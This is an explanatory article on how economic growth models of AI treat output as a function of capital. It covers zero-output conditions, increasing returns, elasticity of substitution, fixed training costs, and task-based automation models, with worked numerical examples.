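# How AI output depends on capital: zero-output and increasing-returns assumptions in models of automation and growth

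## What do the zero-output and increasing-returns assumptions say?

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) and growth usually treat AI as capital, meaning equipment used to produce other things, mainly chips, data centres and robots. Their models often produce a threshold result, in which growth continues much as before until the stock of machines or the share of automated work passes a certain value. After that, the growth rate itself may keep rising, or output may stop depending on human labour.

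These results depend mainly on two assumptions about how much AI produces from a given stock of capital. The zero-output condition, Y(0)=0, means that AI with no capital produces nothing. Increasing returns means, roughly, that output rises more than in proportion to capital. Economists use the same phrases, and nearly the same symbols, for claims that differ considerably. A threshold may depend on one of these claims but not another, so readers of this literature need to know which assumption each threshold requires.

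### A data centre as a production function

A production function is a rule that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. For a data centre, the inputs include servers, networking gear, a building, substations, fibre cable, electricity, water, staff and land. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that these together cost about $8.5 billion a year for a US site with one gigawatt of power for its computers. Most of the expense comes up front. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The output is useful work, such as code or answers to questions, which an economist would ideally value at what people will pay for it.

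The shorthand Y(K) shows output as a function of capital (K) alone, so it doesn't specify whether other inputs grow with capital or stay fixed. The difference matters because a second hall of servers adds no output without extra electricity. The fuller form F(K,L) also includes labour (L).

Computing capacity measures capital, not output. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre in September 2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest in May 2026 had that of about 760,000. A production function has to specify whether 7.6 times the computing power yields 7.6 times the useful work.

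The average product of capital is output per unit of capital, Y/K, which is what "AI productivity" usually means. The marginal product is the extra output from one more unit. Suppose one site does work worth $10 billion a year. If two sites together do work worth $18 billion, the second site's marginal product is $8 billion and the average product falls to $9 billion. If they do work worth $24 billion, the marginal product is $14 billion and the average product rises to $12 billion.

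### Complements and substitutes

The value of extra capital also depends on how well it can replace labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one percent. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

A common choice is the CES function, in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. With equal weights on capital and labour it reads

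F(K,L) = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

At σ=1 this becomes √(KL), a case of the Cobb-Douglas function. One unit of each input gives one unit of output whatever σ is. If capital rises to 9 while labour stays at 1, output rises to 1.8 when σ is 0.5, to 3 when σ is 1, to 4 when σ is 2, and to 5 when the inputs are perfect substitutes. When σ is 0.5, the single unit of labour keeps output below 2 however much capital is added.

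Without labour, the same 9 units of capital produce no output at σ=0.5 or σ=1, but they produce 2.25 units at σ=2 and 4.5 under perfect substitution. An input is essential if output is zero without it. In a CES function, both inputs are essential when σ is 1 or less, and neither is when σ is above 1 (Irmen and Maussner, 2017, *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function*). Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the field's models, take σ between capital and labour to be no greater than 1 today, and their central question is whether AI will raise it.

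### How the capital stock changes

Capital grows when people invest and shrinks as equipment wears out. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

new capital = sY − δK.

*Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a survey of Romer's work on growth, uses this equation, as do *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) and most other work on AI and growth. Suppose s is 25%, δ is 10% and the capital stock is 100. With output of 50, investment is 12.5 and wear is 10, so capital grows by 2.5. With output of 40, investment equals wear and the economy is in a steady state. With output of 30, capital shrinks by 2.5.

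Dividing through by K gives the growth rate of capital, s(Y/K) − δ, so capital grows only while its average product, Y/K, exceeds δ/s, which is 0.4 in this example. If the average product falls as capital accumulates, growth from saving alone eventually stops. If it stays constant, the economy has an AK technology, in which output is a fixed multiple A of capital and no labour is needed. Growth then continues forever at the rate sA − δ. Sustained growth therefore requires only constant returns to capital, not increasing returns.

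AI hardware is short-lived, so an economy that relies on it needs a high average product to maintain its capital. Epoch AI's gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Those lifetimes correspond roughly to depreciation rates (δ) of one third and one seventh. If an economy's only capital were servers and it invested a quarter of its output, it would need an average product above 1.33 with three-year equipment, or above 0.57 with seven-year equipment, to keep its capital from shrinking.

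### Three claims about zero

"Zero in, zero out" can mean any of three things.

The zero-output assumption, Y(0)=0, means that AI produces nothing without capital. This is hard to dispute, because a trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing without a processor to run it. But Y has to be the output of AI rather than of the whole economy, which might still produce goods and services without AI.

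F(0,L)=0 is a claim about the economy: people with no capital of any kind make nothing. This is a substantive modelling choice, and other production functions do not make it. Irmen and Maussner mention one, bL + aKL/(K+L), in which workers without equipment still produce bL. If capital is essential, an economy with none has nothing to invest, but Hakenes and Irmen (2008), in *Neoclassical growth and the "trivial" steady state*, showed that a take-off from zero is still mathematically possible under the Inada conditions. These conditions make an input's marginal product infinite as that input approaches zero and zero as it grows without limit, so the first small amount of capital is extremely productive. For instance, if capital grows continuously at the rate s√K, then K=0 forever solves the equation, but so does K=(st/2)², which starts at zero at time t=0 and then rises. This result requires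 continuous time, because in a model with yearly steps, no capital this year means none next year. It also has little practical importance, since no actual economy starts with nothing.

The zero-output assumption, F(K,0)=0, means that capital produces nothing without labour. It fails under full automation. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with an extreme case in which output is AK + BL, so machines still produce AK when there are no workers. Both authors interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar form for an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing expands, output becomes linear in computing and labour, and growth in computing drives growth in output.

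Whether capital is essential and whether labour is essential are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| Production function | No capital, F(0,L) | No labour, F(K,0) |
|---|---|---|
| K^α L^(1−α), Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 0 |
| bL + aKL/(K+L) | bL | 0 |
| AK + K^α L^(1−α), robots beside an ordinary sector | 0 | AK |
| AK + BL, perfect substitutes | BL | AK |

Every row is compatible with Y(0)=0. In the last row, for example, AI's contribution is AK, which is zero when K is zero. So the fact that AI can't run without chips doesn't support the idea that chips need workers.

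### Three meanings of increasing returns

Increasing returns to capital means that output rises more than proportionally when capital alone rises. *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (Romer, 1986) explicitly makes this strong assumption for an unusual kind of capital, knowledge. Each additional unit of knowledge can add more output than the one before, with all other inputs fixed. To keep the growth rate from rising without limit, Romer also assumes diminishing returns in research, so doubling research effort less than doubles the new knowledge produced.

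Increasing returns to scale means that output more than doubles when every input doubles. The benchmark is constant returns, and Jones gives the usual argument for it, which is that a firm can double a factory's output by building an identical factory across the street and staffing it the same way. The second factory can use the same ideas as the first, such as its designs, so doubling the buildings, machines and workers is enough to double output. Doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. Similarly, a second data centre can run a copy of a model that its owner has trained only once.

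Increasing returns to scale do not imply increasing returns to capital. With Y = K^0.5 L^0.8, doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 2.46, which is increasing returns to scale, but doubling capital alone multiplies it by only 1.41. Romer draws the same contrast with Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model of learning by doing, where returns to scale increase but the marginal product of capital falls for a fixed supply of labour. As a result, the growth of the labour force limits the growth of output in Arrow's model, and income per person stops growing if population does, whereas in Romer's model income per person can grow without bound.

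Economists also speak of increasing returns when they mean a feedback that works over time. More output pays for more capital and more research, research improves technology, and better technology raises output again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write output as AK^β, where A is now the level of technology. Labour has dropped out because AI does its work, so investment can increase every remaining input. The growth rate keeps rising if

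λ/φ + β > 1,

where λ reflects how far extra research effort speeds up progress and φ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from earlier estimates for the US economy, so β only has to exceed 0.68. At β=0.7, doubling capital with technology fixed raises output by just 62%. Returns to capital alone are diminishing, and growth accelerates all the same.

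Accelerating growth of this kind is one meaning of "explosive growth". Erdil and Besiroglu use the term only for a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%.

### Thresholds in capital and thresholds in a parameter

Some thresholds are amounts of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which firms can use a unit of capital either as ordinary equipment or as robots that do the work of θ people. While capital is scarce, wages are low and robots are not worth their cost. As capital per worker rises, wages rise with it, and firms start building robots once

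K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1−α),

where α is the weight of equipment in production. If α is one third and a robot that replaces one worker costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. A $200,000 robot lowers it to $100,000. Nobody has to invent a better robot for the economy to cross this line. Ordinary growth in capital per worker gets there eventually, provided it continues.

Other thresholds are values of a parameter, so an economy cannot cross them by saving more. The standard example comes from the task model, in which output combines many tasks and capital can do a share b of them. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. In Trammell and Korinek's version, if labour (L) stays fixed and capital grows without limit, output approaches a ceiling of L/(1−b)². This is 4 times what labour alone could make when b is 50%, 100 times when b is 90%, and 10,000 times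 when b is 99%. Raising b lifts the ceiling, but only full automation (b=100%) removes it.

Neither example uses increasing returns in any of the three senses. Both functions have constant returns to scale, and both thresholds depend on whether capital can produce without labour. The robot threshold is where firms start producing this way, and b=100% is where doing so first becomes possible. With s and δ constant, a critical capital stock does require increasing returns to capital over some range. An economy below this level shrinks towards a lower steady state, and one above it grows towards a higher one. A larger stock can grow where a smaller one shrinks only if the average product of capital rises between them.

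## When does AI output per unit of capital rise as capital grows?

With increasing returns to capital, output grows more than in proportion to capital, so the average product, Y/K, rises, as a critical capital stock requires. An argument that starts instead from a rising marginal product also needs an assumption about output at zero capital, because a rising marginal product does not by itself make the average product rise.

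### From the marginal product to the average product

A function is convex if its marginal product never falls as capital grows, so its graph is straight or bends upwards. It is concave if its marginal product never rises. A straight line between any two points on a convex graph lies on or above the graph.

Take a capital stock K and a smaller stock aK, where a is a fraction between 0 and 1. The smaller stock lies between zero and K, so convexity implies

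Y(aK) ≤ aY(K) + (1−a)Y(0).

If Y(0)=0, the last term disappears, leaving Y(aK) ≤ aY(K). Half the capital produces at most half the output. Dividing both sides by aK gives

Y(aK)/(aK) ≤ Y(K)/K.

The smaller stock therefore never has the higher average product, whatever the values of K and the fraction a, so Y/K never falls as capital grows. For a concave function, both inequalities are reversed, so Y/K never rises. The AK production function is a straight line through the origin, which is both convex and concave, so its average product is constant.

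The proof also works under a weaker assumption than Y(0)=0. In the convex case, Y(0) ≤ 0 is enough to show that Y/K rises, and in the concave case, Y(0) ≥ 0 is enough to show that it falls. Y/K therefore still falls in an economy that produces something without AI and has diminishing returns to AI capital. Only the claim that Y/K rises can fail when output at zero capital is positive.

### The exact condition

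Differentiating Y/K gives a test that works at any single capital stock:

d(Y/K)/dK = (Y/K²) · (KY′/Y − 1),

where Y′ is the marginal product. The term KY′/Y is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, or roughly the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. As long as output is positive, Y/K rises where this elasticity exceeds 1 and falls where it is below 1.

The average product of capital rises when the marginal product is above it, even if the marginal product has begun to fall. Similarly, a new mark of 80 raises a student's average of 70 even if the previous mark was 90. Convexity is therefore sufficient (given Y(0)=0) but not necessary for the average product to rise.

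Bruckner and Ostrow (1962), in *Some Function Classes Related to the Class of Convex Functions*, studied continuous, non-negative functions that are zero at zero. They call such a function "starshaped" if it satisfies the inequality Y(aK) ≤ aY(K) from the proof above, and they show that these are exactly the functions whose average, Y(K)/K, never falls. Every convex function in their class is starshaped, but some starshaped functions are not convex. One of their examples, K² − K³, is convex only up to K=1/3, but its average, K − K², rises until K=1/2. Between K=1/3 and K=1/2, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last one did, but still more than the average.

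The condition that any two stocks of capital produce at least as much together as apart is weaker than a rising average product. Bruckner and Ostrow show that it can hold while the average falls over some ranges. Their example can be applied to a data centre built hall by hall, in which each finished hall produces 1 and a part-finished hall produces the square of the finished fraction. One hall has an average product of 1. One and a half halls produce 1.25, for an average of 0.83, and two halls bring the average back to 1. Doubling the capital always at least doubles the output, yet Y/K dips between one finished hall and the next. Evidence that one big site outproduces two small ones would therefore not show that output per unit of capital rises throughout the range between them.

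### How much capital does it take to reach a productivity of 2?

A hypothetical economy that invests a tenth of its output and loses a fifth of its equipment to wear each year needs an average product of capital (Y/K) of 2 to maintain its capital. If units are chosen so that one unit of capital produces one unit of output, the amount of capital needed to raise Y/K to 2 depends on these assumptions.

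Start with the power function Y = K^θ. Its elasticity is θ at every capital stock, and its average product is K^(θ−1). For θ above 1, productivity reaches 2 at

K = 2^(1/(θ−1)).

| θ | Y/K is at least 2 when | Change in Y/K when capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | K is below about 0.001 | −7% |
| 1 | never | 0 |
| 1.1 | K is at least 1,024 | +7% |
| 1.25 | K is at least 16 | +19% |
| 1.5 | K is at least 4 | +41% |
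| 2 | K is at least 2 | +100% |

Any θ above 1 produces a threshold, and the inequality reverses when θ is below 1. With θ=0.9, AI capital is highly productive only when the amount of it is close to zero.

The threshold is very sensitive to θ when returns are only slightly increasing. At θ=1.1, each doubling of capital raises productivity by about 7%, so productivity reaches 2 after ten doublings, at a threshold of 1,024. At θ=1.05, it takes twenty doublings, and the threshold is about 1.05 million. If θ is known only to lie between 1.05 and 1.1, a threshold exists, but its location is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand.

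### What if output is positive without capital?

Now keep θ=1.5 and add 1 to output, so that Y = 1 + K^1.5. The marginal product is the same as before at every capital stock, and it still rises with capital. But the average product is now

Y/K = 1/K + √K,

which is enormous when K is tiny. At K=0.1 it is about 10.3. It falls to 2 at K=1, bottoms out at 1.89 when K is about 1.59, and climbs back to 2 at K=2.618. (Writing x for √K turns the condition Y/K=2 into (x−1)(x²−x−1)=0, which has two positive solutions.) So productivity is below 2 only between K=1 and K=2.618. Without the added 1, it was below 2 for every stock smaller than 4.

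The size of the addition also matters. If output at zero capital is 0.1, productivity is below 2 between about K=0.06 and K=3.90, so the upper threshold barely moves from 4 and the exception near zero is small. If output at zero capital is above about 1.19, productivity never falls below 2, so there is no threshold.

The added 1 makes sense only if Y includes more than AI's own output. Suppose Y is everything a country produces and K is only its AI hardware. Then the added 1 is what people produce without AI, and Y/K is high at K=0.1 because the whole country's output is divided by a small amount of hardware. The ratio is meaningless as a measure of how good the chips are, but it still matters for investment, because a country can buy chips with income that AI had no part in earning. A model therefore has to separate the use of Y/K to measure chip productivity from its use in calculating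 investment.

A published growth model shows how far convexity and a rising average product can come apart. Giombini, Grassetti and Sanchez Carrera (2023), in *Economic growth, poverty traps and cycles*, use an S-shaped function for output per person. With the numbers from one of their illustrations, it is

f(k) = 6/(1 + e^(0.9−0.2k)),

where k is capital per person. The function is convex up to k=4.5, and over that range the marginal product rises from 0.25 to 0.30. But output at zero capital is 1.73, so the average product starts out unboundedly high and has fallen to 0.67 by k=4.5. It goes on falling after that. In fact the elasticity stays below 0.57 for every parameter value that Giombini and colleagues allow, so in their model output per unit of capital never rises at all.

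Subtracting 1.73 from output at every capital stock makes this function zero at zero capital and changes the result. The average product now rises from about 0.25 to a peak of 0.29 at k=6.7, well beyond the end of the convex stretch, and then falls. The marginal product is the same in both versions.

### Fixed costs

A fixed cost tends to make output per unit of capital rise as capital grows, whereas positive output at zero capital tends to make it fall. Training is a fixed cost of AI, because a developer must train a model before anyone can use it. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, treats the computing used for training as a fixed cost and the computing used to run the trained AI as a variable one.

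Subtracting a fixed cost of 1 from the power function with θ = 1.5 gives Y = K^1.5 − 1 when K is above 1, and zero output otherwise. Output per unit of capital then reaches 2 at about K = 4.86 instead of K = 4. There is still only one threshold, but the fixed cost raises it by about a fifth.

A fixed cost can also create a threshold where production itself has no increasing returns. Let

Y = max(0, 3K − C),

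where C is the fixed cost. Once production starts, every extra unit of capital adds exactly 3. The average product is 3 − C/K, which rises with K and reaches 2 at K=C. One way to picture this is to write output as 3(K − C/3). The first C/3 units of capital do nothing but train the model, and the rest produce 3 each. At K=C, training takes up a third of the capital, so the average over all of it is 2.

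Jones (2007) makes the same argument in *Growth and Ideas*, using a new antibiotic that costs $800 million to develop and then $10 to make each dose. A company that spends $1.6 billion in total gets 80 million doses at an average cost of $20, while one that spends $8 billion gets 720 million doses at an average cost of about $11.

The whole function max(0, 3K − C) is convex, because its marginal product jumps from 0 to 3 when production starts and never falls, so the proof applies to it. As capital grows, the fixed cost is spread over more units and average product rises towards the marginal product of 3, but never beyond it. The average product of K^1.5, by contrast, has no upper limit. If the marginal product in the fixed-cost function were 2.1 instead of 3, average product would not reach 2 until K = 10C, and if it were 2 or less, average product would never reach 2.

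### Telling the two apart

Near a threshold, output with a fixed cost can look almost identical to output with a rising marginal product. For example, with a fixed cost of C = 4, the function 3K − 4 touches K^1.5 at K = 4, where both have an output of 8, a marginal product of 3 and an elasticity of 1.5.

| Capital | Y/K with K^1.5 | Y/K with 3K − 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
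| 5 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.96 |

The functions are hard to tell apart from data on centres of sizes 3 to 5 alone, but their forecasts for size 100 differ by a factor of more than three.

Kariel and Savagar (2024), in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity*, make a similar point about firms in general. Using data on roughly 50,000 UK firms a year from 1997 to 2021, they find that returns to scale, measured across all of a firm's variable inputs rather than capital alone, have risen. Separate indicators suggest that fixed costs have risen too. Either change lets a firm produce more cheaply as it grows. The two are hard to distinguish within a firm, but they affect economy-wide productivity differently.

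Y/K can rise with capital within each company without rising for the economy, because every new company has its own fixed cost. Suppose ten AI developers each have capital K = C and produce Y = 3K − C, where C is the fixed cost. Their combined average product is 2. If the economy doubles its capital by adding ten more developers of the same size, the average product is still 2. If all twenty merge and train one model, it rises to 2.95. Whether Y/K rises for the economy therefore depends on whether new capital goes to existing developers or to new ones. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI-intensive industries will become more concentrated, because average costs fall as a developer serves more customers. If that is right, the merged case is the closer approximation.

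### Is the training cost really fixed?

The argument also assumes that C stays fixed as K grows, which is doubtful. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models the cost of building an AI system as a function of the accuracy required. A developer with more capital may well choose to train a better model. If it always spent a third of its capital on training, output would be 3 × (2/3)K, or 2K, and the average product would be 2 at every level of K. More training might raise the 3, but that gain would come from a better model rather than from spreading a fixed cost.

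A developer pays for a training run once and can use the model for years. Once the run ends, all of the developer's capital is free to produce, and the average product is 3 at any size. The threshold then applies to the decision to train, not to running the model afterwards. In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a supplier trains a model if the expected profit margin on all future use, discounted to the present, covers the training cost. Ignoring discounting, a model that costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 above running costs on each job needs 500 million jobs to cover its training cost. Continual retraining would weaken this objection by making the training cost recurring, and *GATE* notes that developers now update their models continuously.

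Whether AI output per unit of capital rises also depends on who owns the capital. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the firms that use AI pay for each job and bear none of the training cost directly. A firm therefore gets no more AI work per dollar when it buys a thousand jobs than when it buys one, even though its supplier has large economies of scale.

### Existence, uniqueness and location

Whether output per unit of capital, Y/K, ever reaches a threshold such as 2 depends mainly on returns to capital. Y(0)=0 and a rising marginal product ensure that Y/K never falls, but it could level off below 2. For example, the function Y = K²/(1+K) meets both conditions, but its Y/K is K/(1+K), which never reaches 1. Y/K is certain to reach 2 if the elasticity of output with respect to capital stays above 1 by some fixed margin, as it does for K^θ with θ above 1. It also reaches 2 if there is a fixed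 cost and a constant marginal product above 2.

Combined with convexity, Y(0)=0 rules out a second region of high productivity at very small capital stocks, so every stock above the threshold meets the target and every stock below it misses. Convexity is needed for this as well. With a fixed cost and slightly diminishing returns, as in Y = 3K^0.9 − 1, productivity reaches a target of 2 at K=1 but drops below it again at about K=52, so there is a maximum efficient amount of AI capital as well as a minimum.

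As long as θ is above 1, its exact value affects only where the threshold lies. Adding a fixed cost to a function that already has increasing returns also only moves the threshold. The effect of output at zero capital depends on the amount. A small amount adds a second crossing near zero and slightly lowers the upper one, while a large enough amount removes both.

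## Which production functions are standard in growth and automation models?

Most growth models assume constant returns to scale in capital and labour together, and diminishing returns to capital alone. Many also have increasing returns, but nearly always from ideas, which any number of machines and workers can use at once. Economists rarely assume that capital alone has increasing returns. They differ much more over whether anything can be produced without capital or without labour, and much of the work on automation consists of changing that assumption.

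### Solow's growth model

The modern literature starts with Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. Solow was replying to an earlier model by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions:

F(K,L) = min(K/u, L/v).

With fixed proportions, each unit of output takes u units of capital and v units of labour, so a machine without an operator adds nothing. Solow objected that in such an economy, either workers or machines pile up unused unless saving and population growth happen to match.

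Solow's growth model lets firms substitute capital for labour and assumes constant returns to scale. The second assumption amounts to assuming that there is no scarce input, such as land, that can't be increased. In Solow's main case, output is zero without both capital and labour, and the marginal product of capital falls as capital grows. The Cobb-Douglas function, K^α L^(1−α), has both properties.

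The theory doesn't need those zeros, though. One of Solow's diagrams allows production without capital, and one of the worked examples lets either input produce alone:

Y = (aK^p + L^p)^(1/p), with p between 0 and 1.

When p is ½, this multiplies out to a²K + L + 2a√(KL). The first term is what machines make alone, the second is what workers make alone, and the third is the gain from combining them. With a=1, four machines and one worker produce 9 units. The machines alone would make 4 and the worker alone would make 1, so combining them adds 4.

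### When does a CES function need both inputs?

Solow's example is a CES function with σ=2. The general form is

F(K,L) = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is a weight between 0 and 1 and ρ = (σ−1)/σ. To see why labour is essential only when σ is 1 or less, let L go to zero.

- If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so L^ρ goes to zero and output falls to a^(1/ρ)K. Capital still produces.
- If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ grows without limit. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is negative too, so output goes to zero.
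- If σ equals 1, the function is K^a L^(1−a), which is zero when L is zero.

Swapping K and L gives the same results for capital. A CES function therefore makes either both inputs essential or neither. A modeller who thinks that labour can produce output without capital, but not the reverse, has to use a different function.

Returns to capital alone don't depend on σ in this way. The elasticity of output with respect to capital is

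aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ),

which is below 1 whenever there is any labour. By the test in the previous section, output per unit of capital falls as capital grows. With σ=2, equal weights and one worker, it is 1 with one machine, 0.44 with nine and 0.30 with a hundred. It never drops below 0.25, which is what a machine produces with no worker at all.

Economists moved from Cobb-Douglas to CES partly because Cobb-Douglas fixes labour's share of income at 1−α, but that share has declined in advanced economies since the 1980s. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and finds CES functions in several of the best-known models of AI and growth, including Trammell and Korinek's. It also reports that estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, fall on both sides of 1, largely because researchers identify it under different assumptions.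 The data therefore have not settled whether σ is above or below 1. Even a precise estimate would come from economies with plenty of both inputs, so using it to predict output with no workers would be a long extrapolation.

### AK: output proportional to capital

The Harrod-Domar function is linear in capital as long as some workers are idle. Growth economists of the 1980s reached the linear AK form, Y = AK, by counting skills and knowledge as capital, so that people could accumulate every input that mattered. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, points out that models of this type treat knowledge like a personal skill, which only one employer can use at a time. They have no increasing returns because they include no input that everyone can use at once.

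AK is attractive because saving affects growth permanently, unlike in Solow's main case. If A is 0.5 and 7% of capital wears out each year, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows by 3% a year, and one that invests 25% grows by 5.5%. However, Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, argues that if permanent changes in variables such as the investment rate permanently changed growth, US growth rates should show large, lasting shifts, and they do not. Jones concludes that the record is inconsistent with many AK-style models. This is good evidence against AK as an account of the past century, when machines needed operators, but much weaker evidence against it for an economy in which they don't.

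### Knowledge that spills over

Romer's 1986 model has the strongest increasing returns of any in this survey, but they are external to the individual firm. Each firm's output depends on its own knowledge, z, and on the knowledge of all firms together, Z, because firms can't patent their discoveries perfectly or keep them secret. Romer assumes that output is concave in the firm's own inputs when Z is fixed, but convex in knowledge when z and Z rise together.

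For example, suppose a firm's output is z^0.6 Z^0.6, where z is its own knowledge and Z is knowledge across the economy, with labour and equipment fixed. If one firm doubles its knowledge, its output rises by 52%, but if every firm does, each firm's output rises by 130%. Returns to knowledge are therefore diminishing for a firm deciding whether to invest, but increasing for the economy as a whole.

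Romer assumed increasing returns because growth had sped up over the long run, whereas diminishing returns would suggest a slowdown. Output per hour grew by roughly 0% a year in the Netherlands from 1700 to 1785, when it was the most productive country. It grew by 0.5% and then 1.4% a year in the next leader, the United Kingdom, up to 1890, and by 2.3% a year in the United States, which led from 1890 to 1979.

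A simpler version makes workers' know-how proportional to the economy's capital stock. Peretto and Seater (2007), in *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change*, write it as F(K,KL). With a Cobb-Douglas function, this gives K^α(KL)^(1−α) = K·L^(1−α), so doubling capital alone doubles output. The economy therefore has constant returns to capital and increasing returns to scale, but each firm still faces diminishing returns to capital.

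By 1990 Romer had found a flaw in his 1986 model, in which firms pay for research out of the income left after paying for their other inputs. If a second factory can use the results of that research for free, doubling the other inputs is enough to double output. Under competition, payments for those inputs then use up all the revenue, leaving nothing to pay for the research.

### Ideas as a separate input

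Romer's 1990 model separates ideas from inputs that only one user can have at a time. In one of the paper's examples, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering to design a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year in one factory. Adding a second factory with the same number of workers doubles the firm's total storage output without further engineering. With 20,000 hours of engineering, the firm could have designed a 30-megabyte drive. Doubling every input, including engineering, therefore produces twice as many drives, each with 1.5 times the capacity, which triples total storage.

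In the full model, an idea is a design for a new type of machine. With A designs and the capital stock spread evenly over them, output (in suitable units) is

Y = H^α L^β A^(α+β) K^(1−α−β),

where H is skilled labour and L is unskilled labour. More designs raise output even if the amount of capital stays the same, because each type of machine has diminishing returns of its own, so ten machines of ten types are worth more than ten of one type. If α+β is two thirds, doubling capital and both kinds of labour doubles output. Doubling the designs as well multiplies it by about 3.2. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%.

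Romer also assumes that the output of new designs is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the existing stock of designs. Romer acknowledges that this makes unbounded growth closer to an assumption than a result. The rule also implies that growth should rise with the amount of research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argues that evidence from industrialised countries contradicts this, and modifies the model to fit the evidence. In the simple version that Jones gives in *Growth and Ideas*, the existing stock of ideas, A, enters the rule as A^φ, with φ below 1 in the main case. Romer and Jones disagree about how fast A grows, but both accept constant returns to capital and labour for a given A.

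### Why not let the firm have increasing returns?

Increasing returns inside a firm are incompatible with the standard theory of competitive prices. In that theory, no firm is large enough to influence prices, and firms pay each input its marginal product. A firm that uses K units of capital pays K times capital's marginal product, Y′. This payment is a fraction KY′/Y of the firm's revenue, which is the elasticity from the previous section. Output per unit of capital rises with K exactly when this elasticity is above 1, which would mean that the firm pays more for capital than it receives in revenue.

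With four units of capital, Y = K^1.5 gives an output of 8 and a marginal product of 3. A firm that pays each unit its marginal product therefore owes 12 and loses 4. The fixed-cost function Y = 3K − 4 gives the same output and marginal product at this size, so the firm again loses 4. This loss is the fixed cost, which marginal-product pricing never recovers.

Cheaper capital doesn't make increasing returns compatible with perfect competition. Suppose a firm with Y = K^1.5 sells its output at 1 per unit and can rent any amount of capital at 2 per unit. It loses money with three units of capital, breaks even with four, and with a hundred produces 1,000 and pays 200. Its profit keeps rising as it adds capital, so it would never choose to stop growing. One firm would end up with the whole market and would no longer take prices as given.

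Even when returns to capital are diminishing, a firm can't pay for capital, labour and ideas at their marginal products. With the production function K^(1/3)(AL)^(2/3), where A stands for ideas, a firm with revenue of $100 million pays $33 million for capital and $67 million for labour, which leaves nothing. Paying the owner of the ideas their marginal product would take another $67 million. Jones and Romer both use this argument to show that a competitive economy can't pay for ideas the way it pays for machines.

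Growth models differ in how new technology is funded. In Solow's model, technology is free to everyone and nobody has to pay for it. In Karl Shell's, the government funds it. In Kenneth Arrow's, firms create knowledge unintentionally as a by-product of investment. In Romer's 1986 model, firms invest in knowledge deliberately and pay for it out of leftover income, but Romer later rejected this way of funding it. His 1990 model instead drops competitive pricing for machines. A patent lets the owner of a design charge more than the machine costs to supply. If capital's exponent is one third, the price is three times that cost, and competition to buy designs passes the resulting profit on to researchers.

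Solow also argues for constant returns in industries where firms have ordinary fixed costs. Even if each firm has a most efficient size, a competitive industry can grow by adding firms of that size, so total output rises in proportion to inputs. This approximation is good when the efficient firm is small compared with the market. It is doubtful for AI, because a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs tens of billions of dollars and only a few companies train the largest models.

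### Production as a list of tasks

Automation models ask which jobs the machines do. The simplest comes from Joseph Zeira's 1998 work. In the version that Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present, output combines n tasks:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ,

where the exponents add up to 1. At first, one unit of labour performs one unit of any task. Once someone has automated a task, a unit of capital can do it instead. Adding up the exponents of the automated tasks gives α, and the whole expression reduces, apart from a constant, to A·K^α L^(1−α). This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, but now α measures how much of production people have automated.

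It follows that more automation should raise both the growth rate and capital's share of income. For most of the twentieth century both were fairly stable. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo addressed this by letting research create new tasks for people as well as automate old ones, so the automated share need not rise. They also let the elasticity of substitution between tasks differ from 1. With a share b of tasks automated, the usual form is

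Y = A · [b^(1−ρ)K^ρ + (1−b)^(1−ρ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This is a CES function whose weights change with automation. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard that flexibility as the main advance on older models, in which the weights are fixed features of technology.

When σ is 1 or less, the formula gives zero output at zero capital. This is misleading, because workers in the underlying model can still do the automated tasks. Aghion and colleagues state that the formula applies only when each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour, that is, when K/b exceeds L/(1−b). Below that threshold, workers also do automated tasks, and since a unit of capital and a unit of labour do the same work in those tasks, output is A(K+L).

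Suppose A is 1, a third of tasks are automated and there are 100 workers. The formula holds for capital above 50 units but not below it. With 20 units of capital, output is 120, and with none it is 100. Putting K=0 into the formula would give zero output and wrongly suggest that capital is essential in the model. Output does fall to zero without labour, because capital cannot do the other two thirds of the tasks.

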